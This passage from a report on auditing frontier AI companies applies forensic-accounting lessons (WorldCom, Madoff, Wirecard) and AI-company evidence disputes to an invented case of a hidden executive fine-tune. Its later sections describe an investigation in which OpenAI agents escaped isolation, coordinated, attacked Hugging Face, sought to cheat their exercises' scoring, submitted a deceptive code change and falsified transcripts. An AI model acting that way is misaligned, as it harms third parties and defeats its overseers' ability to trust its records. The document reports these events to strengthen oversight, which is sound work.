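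An auditor who wanted to use the scheduler's log would probably need two certificates. An engineer would certify that the scheduler records jobs accurately, and whoever made the copy would certify that it matches the original. The audited company's executives could still argue that the entries were untrue, because a certificate establishes only authenticity. The person best qualified to certify that the scheduler works may also be the administrator whom the auditor suspects of changing its log.

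### When the machine can't be copied, stopped or moved

A frontier developer's storage is too large to copy in full. NIST's table of common storage media gives 400 gigabytes as the usual maximum for a hard drive, and 10 petabytes would fill 25,000 such drives. Copying that much at 10 gigabytes a second would take about eleven and a half days, and the cluster would keep changing the data during the copy.

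The auditor can instead copy the small records whole, including the scheduler's database, the code repository and the permission logs. For large files such as checkpoints, the auditor can record a hash of each and deposit the list with somebody outside the company. The auditor can then use the list to identify any checkpoint the company later hands over, but if the company deletes a checkpoint, the auditor can't learn what the model did from the hash alone. Hashing a file requires reading all of it, so hashing everything would take about as long as copying it. The auditor should start with files from the accounts and dates that the employee named.

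Stopping the cluster would keep the records from changing, but at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a day's halt on 20,000 GPUs would waste nearly $1 million. NIST's guide warns about the cost of taking a critical system offline for even a few hours. Many storage systems can take a snapshot, a view of their files at one moment, while work continues. Snapshots are quick to take because the system copies nothing at first and then keeps the old version of anything that changes.

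A snapshot of storage leaves out whatever is only in the chips' memory, so it could miss a model that somebody loaded and then deleted from disk. Snapshots of different systems may also be taken a few minutes apart, so a job could appear in the scheduler snapshot when its checkpoint is not yet in the storage snapshot, and the auditor shouldn't mistake that for tampering. More seriously, the snapshot usually stays on the company's own system, where an administrator may be able to delete it unless the company has locked it.

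For logs that expire, the auditor needs somebody with authority to suspend deletion, such as the company's board or, in a lawsuit, a judge. The New York Times and several other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025 the court in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep and set aside all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. A later order, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), ended that duty from 26 September, although OpenAI had to keep most of what it had already saved.

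A preservation order can't bring back records that are already gone, and it alerts everyone in the company to the investigation. It can also cover the records of people who have nothing to do with the dispute. OpenAI, for example, objected to having to keep conversations its users had chosen to delete. The order also relies on the company to carry it out. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI took no steps to comply, and that it had to replace over a million of the 20 million conversations chosen for a sample because it had continued to delete them. OpenAI denies violating the order.

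Data can become impractical to use even if no one deletes it. According to the same motion, OpenAI keeps its logs searchable for 30 days and then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. An auditor who asks only that the company "keep" its logs may get an archive that takes months to search, so the request should specify that the logs stay searchable.

If the company rents machines, the auditor can't take the provider's disks because they may hold other customers' data. The company can instead authorise the provider to send a snapshot of the company's virtual disks, along with usage logs and invoices, directly to the auditor. This keeps the company's administrators out of the chain of custody. But once a customer ends a rental, the provider normally clears the machine for someone else. An invoice might still show that the company rented eight GPUs on the night of 3 March, but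 not what it used them for.

Weights need different handling because a thief who obtained them could run the model. The auditor can hash and test them inside the company, and ask for an encrypted copy to be kept in a vault that opens only when the auditor and the company both enter their keys. Under this arrangement, no other examiner can repeat the tests elsewhere, and the auditor has to trust the company's hardware while running them.

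The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) shows how an inspection on a company's premises can work. It governs the News Plaintiffs' access to data that Microsoft, a co-defendant, holds on the later training of OpenAI's models. Inspectors use a secured laptop in a locked room, leave their phones outside and sign in and out. Their notes may include file names and statistics but not copied data. To get a copy of a passage, they must identify it by file and line number, and Microsoft then has seven business days to produce it or object.

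Microsoft's staff may watch the inspectors only from outside the room and only to prevent copying. This keeps the inspectors' thinking partly private, though each passage they request still reveals what interests them. The inspectors must also give five days' notice, which is reasonable in a lawsuit over books and articles. If an auditor were looking for a hidden model, the same notice would give executives five days to move it.

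### Who runs the query

Most of these substitutes end with someone running a query, such as a request for every job that ran in March. The result can range from strong evidence to almost none, depending on who runs the query.

An auditor with direct read access signs in with an account that can view records but not change them. The auditor can follow up a strange result at once, without explaining why, and the company can't filter the answer after seeing the question. The company can still limit which records the account can access. An administrator can set Slurm to hide other users' jobs, or can set up a database "view", a stored selection of rows that looks like the whole table. The auditor should therefore check the account's permissions and compare the number of rows with a count from another source. Heavy searches can slow down a live system, so the company may offer a duplicate database,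 which the auditor has to check against the original.

A company that refuses to give outsiders an account on the cluster may let the auditor watch an employee run the query. The auditor should write the query, choose when it runs and see the whole output before anybody edits it. An administrator who knows the system may spot a mistake in the query that an outsider would miss. But the auditor can't easily tell whether the screen is showing the live database or a doctored copy, or whether a familiar command has been redefined to leave out one account's records. To test this, the auditor can submit a small job that morning, under a name that only the auditor knows, and check that it appears in the results. If it does, the database is probably live, but older entries could still be missing.

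An extract is a file that the company prepares on its own and sends to the auditor. It takes little work to produce and exposes little of the company's other data, and sometimes it is the best an auditor can get. METR, for instance, worked partly from transcripts that OpenAI had selected. A hash of the extract shows only that nobody has changed the file since the hash was calculated, so an employee could have removed a row beforehand. The auditor can make such tampering riskier by asking for the exact query and the row count, then returning without notice to watch somebody rerun the query.

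### The inspection at OpenAI

The news organisations' lawsuit has involved both direct searches and extracts. In February 2024, The Times asked OpenAI for documents about its use of Times articles in training. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the training data. At a hearing that September, OpenAI said it didn't have tools to search the data efficiently, and the court ordered an inspection in a "sandbox". The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts would search the data in a single room in San Francisco.

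The two sides agreed to a protocol on 4 October, but by 1 November they were disputing how it had worked in practice. In a joint letter to the court, the News Plaintiffs said that they had spent 27 person-days in the sandbox and found millions of their works, but were far from finished. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI had refused to install some software and shut down searches that were still running.

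OpenAI replied in the same letter that it had organised hundreds of terabytes of data for the plaintiffs, built a powerful virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and installed hundreds of tools. It blamed the disruptions on badly formed searches by the plaintiffs' consultants, which it said had overwhelmed the file system. It also said the plaintiffs had requested software that didn't exist and hadn't supplied the information it needed to run some of their searches for them, as it had offered to do.

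In the New York Times copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines on 14 November. The news report *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* describes a letter of 20 November in which the plaintiffs said that they and their experts had spent over 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but not its folder structure. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that the plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, they told the judge that they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was deliberate.

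OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says instead that The Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the plaintiffs were wrongly storing their searches. OpenAI writes that "no actual data was lost" and that The Times only had to run its searches again.

The missing material was the examiners' own work, which they had left on a machine that OpenAI ran. Neither side claims that the training data itself disappeared. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, an auditor should save each day's queries and results somewhere the company can't reach. Microsoft's later protocol partly allows this by letting inspectors copy their notes to their own device at the end of each day, under supervision.

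The plaintiffs say they then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. They also sought ChatGPT's output logs, and in December 2025 OpenAI produced the sample of 20 million conversations, the size the plaintiffs had agreed to. An AI tool had made over 19 billion redactions to it, roughly a thousand per conversation. According to the plaintiffs' motion, the judge called the result "unusable".

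In 2026 the dispute turned to what OpenAI had been able to search. Magistrate Judge Wang's *Opinion and Order* (2026) found that OpenAI's designated witness was not sufficiently prepared for his deposition (questioning under oath), and that objections and answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" it. After he testified again in April, the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of hiding for two years that it could search its data for their articles and had already done so. In July they asked the court to penalise the company.

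OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid as newspapers say ChatGPT was trained on stolen*, 2026). In August it urged the judge to reject the sanctions request and denied misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). OpenAI's own chronology of the case, which runs to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion.

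Much of the public version of the plaintiffs' motion is redacted, so outsiders can't judge how close OpenAI's earlier searches came to what the plaintiffs wanted. To guard against the problem the plaintiffs allege, an auditor should ask for a signed statement before agreeing to search by hand. It should list every search the company has already run on the data, who ran it and with what tool.

### A custody record for one export

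The contents list of the European edition of ISO/IEC's guideline, ISO/IEC (2016), includes an annex on the minimum documentation for transferring evidence. The record below is for an export from the invented company's scheduler database. R.O. is the auditor and M.K. is the company's database administrator. All times are in UTC.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | No. 17: Slurm job records for all users and clusters, 1 January to 5 October 2026 |
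| Source | Live accounting database on server acct-db-02, queried from M.K.'s workstation |
| Who ran it | R.O. wrote the query; M.K. typed it; R.O. watched and photographed the screen |
| When | 5 October 2026, 14:02 to 14:19; server clock 3 seconds behind R.O.'s |
| Query | `sacct -a -L -D -S 2026-01-01 -E 2026-10-05T14:00 -o ALL -P` |
| Output | 1,284,316 lines, 1.6 gigabytes, no error messages; includes R.O.'s test job from 11:40 |
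| Hash | SHA-256, beginning 9c41 and ending e07b; calculated on the workstation at 14:21 and on both drives by 14:40 |
| Hash deposited | R.O. emailed it to the board's audit committee and an outside law firm at 14:43 |
| Drive A, sealed | R.O. handed it to the law firm at 16:10; seal no. 00482 |
| Drive B, working copy | In a safe to which only R.O. has the key; R.O. took it out on 6 October at 09:05 and returned it at 17:40, with the hash unchanged |

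The real record would give all 64 characters of the hash. The first three options in the query make it cover every user, every cluster and every repeated attempt at a job. The weakest point is the two minutes between the end of the query and the first hash, when somebody at the workstation could have edited the file. R.O. was watching the screen, but a program in the background might not have appeared on it.

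When the executives claim in December that the auditor invented the entry, the law firm can break the seal on drive A and recalculate the hash. If the hash matches the one in the email, the entry was in the file by 14:43 on 5 October, and M.K. can say whether she saw anyone add it. The auditor can then ask to watch the same query run again for the same dates and compare the two files line by line. If the entry is missing from the new file, the company has to explain who removed it after 5 October.

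## What forensic accounting teaches about hidden wrongdoing

Accountants have long dealt with companies whose own managers falsify the records. Official reports on several of the accountants' worst failures describe what the examiners asked for, what they accepted, and which check would have exposed the fraud.

### Routine audits and forensic examinations

In a routine audit, an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts as a whole are free of material misstatement, meaning an error or falsehood large enough to matter to an investor. Checking every transaction would cost too much, so the auditor tests a sample of them, along with the company's controls. The auditor usually treats a document as genuine unless something about it looks wrong.

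A forensic examination starts with a suspicion about particular people or events. The examiner assumes that somebody may have forged or removed records, collects all the evidence relevant to the suspicion, and tries to establish what happened.

The employee's allegation warrants a forensic examination because she accuses people who could order others to change the records. A routine auditor might sample 200 of last year's training jobs, find no problems and correctly report that the company generally follows its procedures. The executives' fine-tune could easily be outside the sample.

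Standards for routine audits require some work on fraud, and they have become stricter. Most auditors outside the United States follow international standards, and the revised standard on fraud, ISA 240, applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. In the United States, the PCAOB has its own rules on fraud and on confirming facts with outsiders, and the cases below show why these rules are needed.

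### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, internal auditors 15% and external auditors 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, but the median was 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees and 23 months for frauds by owners or executives.

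CAQ's *Fighting Fraud a Shared Responsibility* gives the audit profession's reply to the 2%, which is that when an external auditor finds a fraud, the company's earlier defences have often already failed. Because external auditors come late, other people have usually had the first chance to find the easy cases.

All these figures describe only detected frauds. ACFE asked each examiner about the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and counted it only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The figures leave out tips that turned out to be false, so the board of the invented company can't use the 43% to estimate how likely the employee is to be right.

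The same gap affects the figures on concealment. Culprits created false electronic documents in 28% of cases and deleted or withheld genuine ones in 17%. Forgery may be more common, but deletion may also hide fraud better, in which case fewer of those frauds would reach the survey.

The survey is still a good reason to take the employee's tip seriously and go back to her more than once. The auditor should separate what she saw from what she inferred, and ask who else could have seen it. If she heard an engineer complain about a training job in March, the auditor can look for both the engineer and the job. The auditor should also request records for several teams and months at once, so the executives can't work out from the requests who spoke.

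### WorldCom: entries without support

WorldCom was an American telephone company that went bankrupt in 2002. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written by a committee of new board members, documents more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries. Many concerned line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data. An ordinary expense reduces profit at once, whereas a company can spread the cost of an asset over several years. In 2001 and early 2002, WorldCom moved $3.852 billion of line costs into asset accounts, which made it look much more profitable than it was.

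WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, concentrated on identifying risks and assessing the company's controls, and did little testing of the accounting entries themselves. WorldCom's staff repeatedly refused Andersen's requests for access to the computerised general ledger, the master record of all entries, and altered some documents before handing them over. Andersen never told the board's audit committee about these obstacles. The ledger contained hundreds of huge, round-dollar entries without proper support, such as one for $560,000,000 on 17 July 2001.

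WorldCom's internal auditors found the line-cost entries in less than a month. On 29 May 2002, a finance employee attributed a discrepancy between two spending reports to "prepaid capacity", a term the auditors had apparently never heard. One of the auditors got into the computerised journal and quickly found the first entry because the amount was so large and round. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked them to wait until the third quarter because management had some things to "clean up". They ignored him, although their department reported partly to him.

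On 17 June, two of them went to see the accountant who had made one of the entries. She said she didn't know what it was for and that her superiors would have the documents to justify it. They went straight to her director, who claimed not to know what prepaid capacity was, and then to the controller, David Myers. He admitted that he had no documents to support the entries and said he wasn't going to create any. WorldCom announced the misstatement eight days later.

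WorldCom's internal auditors only had to ask for documents that should have existed; they did not have to prove a motive or detect a forgery. Sullivan had a theory to justify the accounting, and some directors found it reasonable. But he could not produce any support from the time of the entries, and the company's new outside auditor rejected the theory.

Sullivan could get such entries made because controls mostly restrain junior staff. At WorldCom, a senior manager could have an entry of hundreds of millions of dollars made with a spoken instruction or an email. Auditors call this management override. The PCAOB's fraud standard, AS 2401, requires them to test journal entries for it. The warning signs listed in the standard include round numbers and entries with little or no explanation.

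A senior person at an AI company could likewise order an exemption from screening, a force push, or an endpoint that doesn't store conversations, so the auditor should ask for the documentation supporting each one. Questioning everyone in the chain on the same afternoon, as WorldCom's internal auditors did, leaves them little time to agree on an answer. But missing documentation is weaker evidence of wrongdoing here than in accounting, because researchers start many jobs without writing down a reason.

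Many WorldCom employees knew or suspected that the accounts were wrong, yet apparently none of them told the internal auditors before April 2002. Some believed that the internal audit department answered to Sullivan, and one senior manager had never heard of it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that frontier developers have internal auditors who report directly to the board. It also notes that current external checks mostly don't cover the risks of using models in-house before release. An internal audit department could look for those risks all year, but only if employees know that it exists and that it doesn't answer to the people they suspect.

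### Madoff: trades that no outsider had recorded

Bernard Madoff told his customers that he was investing their money in shares. He sent them statements of trades that had never happened and paid withdrawals out of other customers' deposits. The fraud came to about $65 billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined his firms repeatedly without discovering the fraud, and its inspector general, David Kotz, later investigated why.

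American brokers hold most of their shares through the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which records how many shares each broker has. If Madoff had bought the shares listed on his statements, DTC would have had them in his firm's account. According to the ABA Journal, he told the inspector general's office that he thought the fraud was finished after the SEC's staff asked for his DTC account number: "Monday morning, they'll call DTC and this will be over." The staff never called DTC. Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled* adds that when examiners asked him about options trading, he said he no longer used options, and they dropped the subject even though internal emails and two magazine articles contradicted him.

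For his own investigation, Kotz (2009) obtained records from DTC, the corporation that clears share trades, and the brokers' regulator. He concluded that one check with DTC would have immediately revealed that Madoff was trading far less than he claimed.

Accountants call this check outside confirmation. It works when the outsider keeps the record for its own purposes and the examiner gets the answer directly. For financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the PCAOB's revised standard, AS 2310, requires auditors to select the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies themselves. An auditor who asks the invented company's cloud provider for invoices should likewise find the contact details without the executives' help.

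### Wirecard: the records that never arrived

The German payments company Wirecard said that much of its revenue came from customers whose card payments went through partner companies, and that a trustee held Wirecard's share of the money in escrow accounts. After the Financial Times accused it of inventing revenue, its supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG in October 2019 to conduct a special investigation.

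KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) lists records that KPMG had not received for the years in question, 2016 to 2018, including the transaction data, the contracts between Wirecard's partners and merchants, and the account statements and bank confirmations for the escrow accounts. Wirecard had no transaction database of its own for at least 2016 and 2017, and its partners had not cooperated. Towards the end of the investigation, KPMG did receive transaction data for December 2019, but it warned that nobody could draw conclusions from that month about the earlier years. An AI company might similarly offer complete logs for October when the allegation concerns March.

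Wirecard claimed that KPMG's investigation had found nothing that required the company to correct its accounts. In *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), it maintained that its revenues had been verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts" and mentioned confirmations of the balances from its partners and trustees. Those confirmations might have satisfied a routine auditor, but the partners and trustees were part of the arrangement under suspicion.

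In June 2020, Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, asked two Philippine banks to confirm that they held the company's money. The banks said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not their client. On 22 June the company announced that €1.9 billion was missing, according to ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review Report*, a European regulator's account of how German authorities had supervised Wirecard.

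KPMG never proved the fraud at Wirecard, but it did report the company's obstruction, which was a reason to distrust the accounts. The journalist Geoffrey Smith quotes KPMG's statement that management had not provided the declaration of completeness the firm asked for. Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit* describes documents that arrived months late and interviews that Wirecard postponed several times. Wirecard blamed the pandemic and said third parties controlled most of the data.

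Delay gives people time to forge the records an examiner has asked for. *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (Irish Times, 2022) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging documents KPMG had requested. He called it an isolated event and denied any part in the wider fraud.

An auditor can reduce this risk by collecting some records without warning. At the invented company, the auditor could copy the permission log and the list of running endpoints on the first morning, before interviewing anyone. ACFE found that median losses were about half as large at organisations that carry out surprise audits, though these organisations may well be better run in other ways. PCAOB standards also require some unpredictability in routine audits.

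Obstruction is evidence of wrongdoing, but innocent companies can be obstructive too, because their lawyers are cautious, their engineers are busy and they have secrets to protect. Suppose 60% of guilty companies and 20% of innocent ones would withhold an important log. A refusal then triples the odds of guilt. A board that thought guilt was 20% likely (odds of 1 to 4) should now think it about 43% likely (3 to 4). These percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that a refusal should increase suspicion substantially without proving guilt.

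The auditor should record each request, its date, the answer and the reason given, and then test the reason. If the company says its March storage log is too confidential to share but has already supplied the logs for February and April, the excuse is hard to believe.

### The SEC staff who had not been bought

The SEC had missed Madoff's fraud so often that people wondered whether he had corrupted its staff. One reason for suspicion was that a former assistant director at the SEC had been in a romantic relationship with Madoff's niece.

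The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* criticised the SEC's staff for doing their job badly but cleared them of having protected Madoff. It found no evidence that anyone who worked on the examinations or investigations had a financial or other improper connection with the Madoff family that influenced their work.

An auditor at the invented company might likewise learn that one of the executives is close to the engineer who set up the unregistered adapter. That would be a reason to look for messages between them, but not evidence that she did him a favour.

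The inspector general's finding about influence was weaker than a confirmation from DTC would have been. DTC's records can establish whether the shares existed, while the finding depended on documents and on what people said about their own motives. The inspector general's office is also part of the SEC, although it operates independently. Still, people under suspicion deserve a clear statement of which accusations the evidence failed to support, even when the rest of the report is damning.

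### Where a fine-tune differs from money

Checking records with outside parties could have exposed Madoff, and it did expose Wirecard, because others also keep records of money and shares. When a company makes a payment, the recipient and at least one bank record it for their own reasons. But a company that runs a small fine-tune on its own machines, using data its own model generated, exchanges nothing with outsiders, so the auditor may have nobody outside the company to ask.

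Some outsiders do hold records that overlap with an AI company's, depending on how the executives went about it.

| Outsider | What it may have on file | Would it reveal the fine-tune? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Machines rented, times, account charged | Only if the run used rented machines, and usually not what they did |
| Chip maker or server supplier | Serial numbers, deliveries, repairs | No, but it helps to establish how many chips the company has |
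| Data vendor | Orders, instructions to writers, delivered files | Only if the executives bought the data; the instructions might then reveal its purpose |
| Another AI developer | Requests to its models, and perhaps the answers | Only if its model wrote the training conversations |
| Code-hosting or sign-in service | Uploads, sign-ins, changes of permission | Not directly, but it may place people at work on a given night |

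These records are much more useful for detecting a large training run than a small one. Training a frontier model in secret would take very many chips, which somebody would have to sell, deliver and repair. The alleged fine-tune needs 29 GPU-hours, which would cost about $58 at $2 an hour. Nobody would query that amount in a monthly bill of $28.8 million, which is what the company would owe if it rented all 20,000 GPUs in the earlier example.

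In accounting, the harm from wrongdoing is usually related to the amount of money involved, so auditors can set a threshold and ignore anything well below it. An AI auditor can't safely apply a similar threshold to the cost of a fine-tune, because that cost gives almost no indication of the harm the fine-tune could do.

A financial fraud also tends to leave a false claim that somebody has to keep defending. Wirecard had to account for the escrow money every time it closed its books, and any of Madoff's customers could ask for their savings back. Once the executives have finished a fine-tune, no outsider is waiting to be paid, and they need to keep only the model, for as long as they want to use it.

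### Employees and backups as substitutes

Employees partly make up for the missing counterparty. Different employees may have prepared the data, complained about a delayed job or helped an executive sign in, and each would have memories and perhaps messages that the executives can't edit. Backups made before any tampering can also help.

Backups and employees are both less independent than a bank. The company usually runs its own backups, and employees depend on it for their pay and may be loyal to the people under investigation. In late 2000, Sullivan gave $20,000 of his own money to each of seven WorldCom managers, including Myers. According to Beresford and colleagues, the recipients said he asked for nothing in return. But accounting staff believed they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully to his instructions.

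Auditors may also have fewer employees to question. WorldCom's fraud needed accountants in several offices to make entries and prepare reports, and eventually one of them admitted that nothing supported the numbers. With a coding agent, one engineer could generate the conversations, write the settings and run the fine-tune in an evening. If she keeps quiet, the closest substitute for a coworker's testimony may be the agent's session log, which she may be able to delete.

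## What outside investigators have managed inside AI companies

In July and August 2026, three outside researchers went into OpenAI to explain an incident by reading the session logs of more than a thousand AI agents. Although nobody had accused the company's leaders of wrongdoing, the investigation is probably the best public test of how much outsiders can learn from a frontier developer's records in a few days.

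### Six days at OpenAI

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a series of hacking exercises, intending to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside investigation that followed. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, joined them under contract.

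The agreement of 29 July listed seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before in an outline of how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the exercises had contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had investigated it. It also left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July, the last day in scope.

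OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for METR's investigators, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask its staff for each dataset. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

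Even so, the investigators worked out when the agents began to communicate, how a few of them came to coordinate hundreds of others, and why they attacked Hugging Face. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have been more interested in understanding how the automatic scoring worked than in stealing the answers.

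### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. Its staff had found them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That search was reasonable for finding attackers, but it couldn't reliably show how typical they were, because an agent that read the messages and kept away from Hugging Face might not have matched it.

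The investigators told OpenAI that the set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied all 1,196 transcripts from the exercises between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the location of the agents' main message board. This selection rule was much simpler than the earlier one and didn't depend on anyone's judgment of what looked suspicious. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts in total.

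METR substantially expanded and revised its findings after each return visit. For example, the investigators thought a word that kept appearing on the board referred to a phase of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. At the invented company, an auditor should ask for every job that ran in a given week, because asking only for "suspicious" jobs lets the company decide which ones are suspicious.

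The investigators could test the new set of transcripts because they had a second record of the same events, a copy of the board with over 70,000 messages and files. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, which accountants call a test of completeness. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were missing some of the agent's actions, so the set contained only a little over 90% of that activity.

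A sample of 100 gives only a rough figure. If the true share was 90%, the typical sampling error is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 3 percentage points

About 19 in 20 such samples would give a result between 84% and 96%, which is good enough to establish that the investigators had most of the activity. The sample would be no use for finding one participant who rarely posted, because an agent that posted 5 of the roughly 63,000 messages would have had less than a 1% chance of appearing in it.

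The test would also have missed agents that communicated only outside the main board, because OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for that board and the sample came from it too. METR found some other channels, but OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through the same software, and METR's own scans suggested that only a small minority went outside it.

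Several other gaps remained:

- On 6 July OpenAI replaced the software that agents had been using to communicate, which erased the earlier messages. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date and otherwise relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.
- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By the 19th, agents had gained administrator rights that might have let them edit it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the board in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.
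- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The team devised a way to estimate the missing times and checked it against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

### Records that the agents had falsified

Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. They believed an automatic scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved the exercises properly, and they wanted to fool it, but OpenAI used no such scorer.

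All the falsified passages the investigators noticed were small experiments and easy to spot. An AI classifier flagged 96 transcripts, but it missed at least one case the team already knew about, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

Skilful falsification might leave nothing to notice. METR doubts there was any because the agents were still developing their methods. Between crude tests and completely hidden falsification, there should have been some moderately skilful attempts, and the investigators found none. This argument is sensible for agents that were learning as they went, but it wouldn't apply to someone who started with a finished method. An auditor who relies on a coding agent's session log should therefore compare it with data the agent couldn't access, such as readings from the chips.

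### A model as the main reader

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 3 million, the whole set came to about 3.9 billion tokens, and one person reading 250 words a minute during working hours would need nearly a century to finish it. AI agents could in principle read it all within ten minutes at the highest rate OpenAI allowed the team.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they admit they had to defer to the agents a good deal.

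Some of the errors were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

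More worryingly, the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first analysis had been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

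GPT-5.6 Sol, which analyzed the transcripts, was itself under investigation because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have caught a lie. Reading the transcripts could also have made the model more inclined to side with the other agents.

METR defends relying on the model by saying that nobody could otherwise have done the work in the time available, which is true. METR also thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. So the findings that people checked against the transcripts deserve more confidence than the general picture of how the agents behaved.

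An auditor in the invented case would face a worse version of the same problem. If somebody had planted the loyalty in the company's main model, the auditor could end up asking that model to search for evidence against the people it favours. It would be safer to use a model from outside the company, running on a machine inside it so that no records leave. The auditor could also measure how much the model misses by adding 40 transcripts with known contents. If the model reports 30 of them, it is catching about 75% of the relevant transcripts, give or take 14 points, provided the added ones are about as hard to find as the real ones.

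The team ran its analysis on OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could presumably have seen the investigators' questions. That hardly mattered because both sides wanted to understand the same incident, but an auditor investigating executives would not want them to see the questions.

### What the company could take out

Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company contained over 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. METR states at the top of the public version that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

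OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR depends on good relations with the companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It acknowledges that these concerns affected some of its judgements during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims.

This kind of pressure seems more likely to soften the wording than to change the facts. But the wording would matter in the invented case, because a board could react very differently to "we found no evidence" and "we were not allowed to look".

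### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues. The company compared the arrangement to regulators keeping permanent inspectors inside the largest banks.

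NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists the same categories as material Anthropic may redact, but includes only "certain" details of architecture.

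A document that METR can read but not publish can still affect its conclusions, but if METR can't read it, nobody outside the company knows what it would have shown. Each excluded category could also hide evidence in the employee's case. The executives could copy a lawyer into their messages and call them privileged, or register the adapter as a customer's fine-tune.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is building a three-tier scheme for outsiders. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

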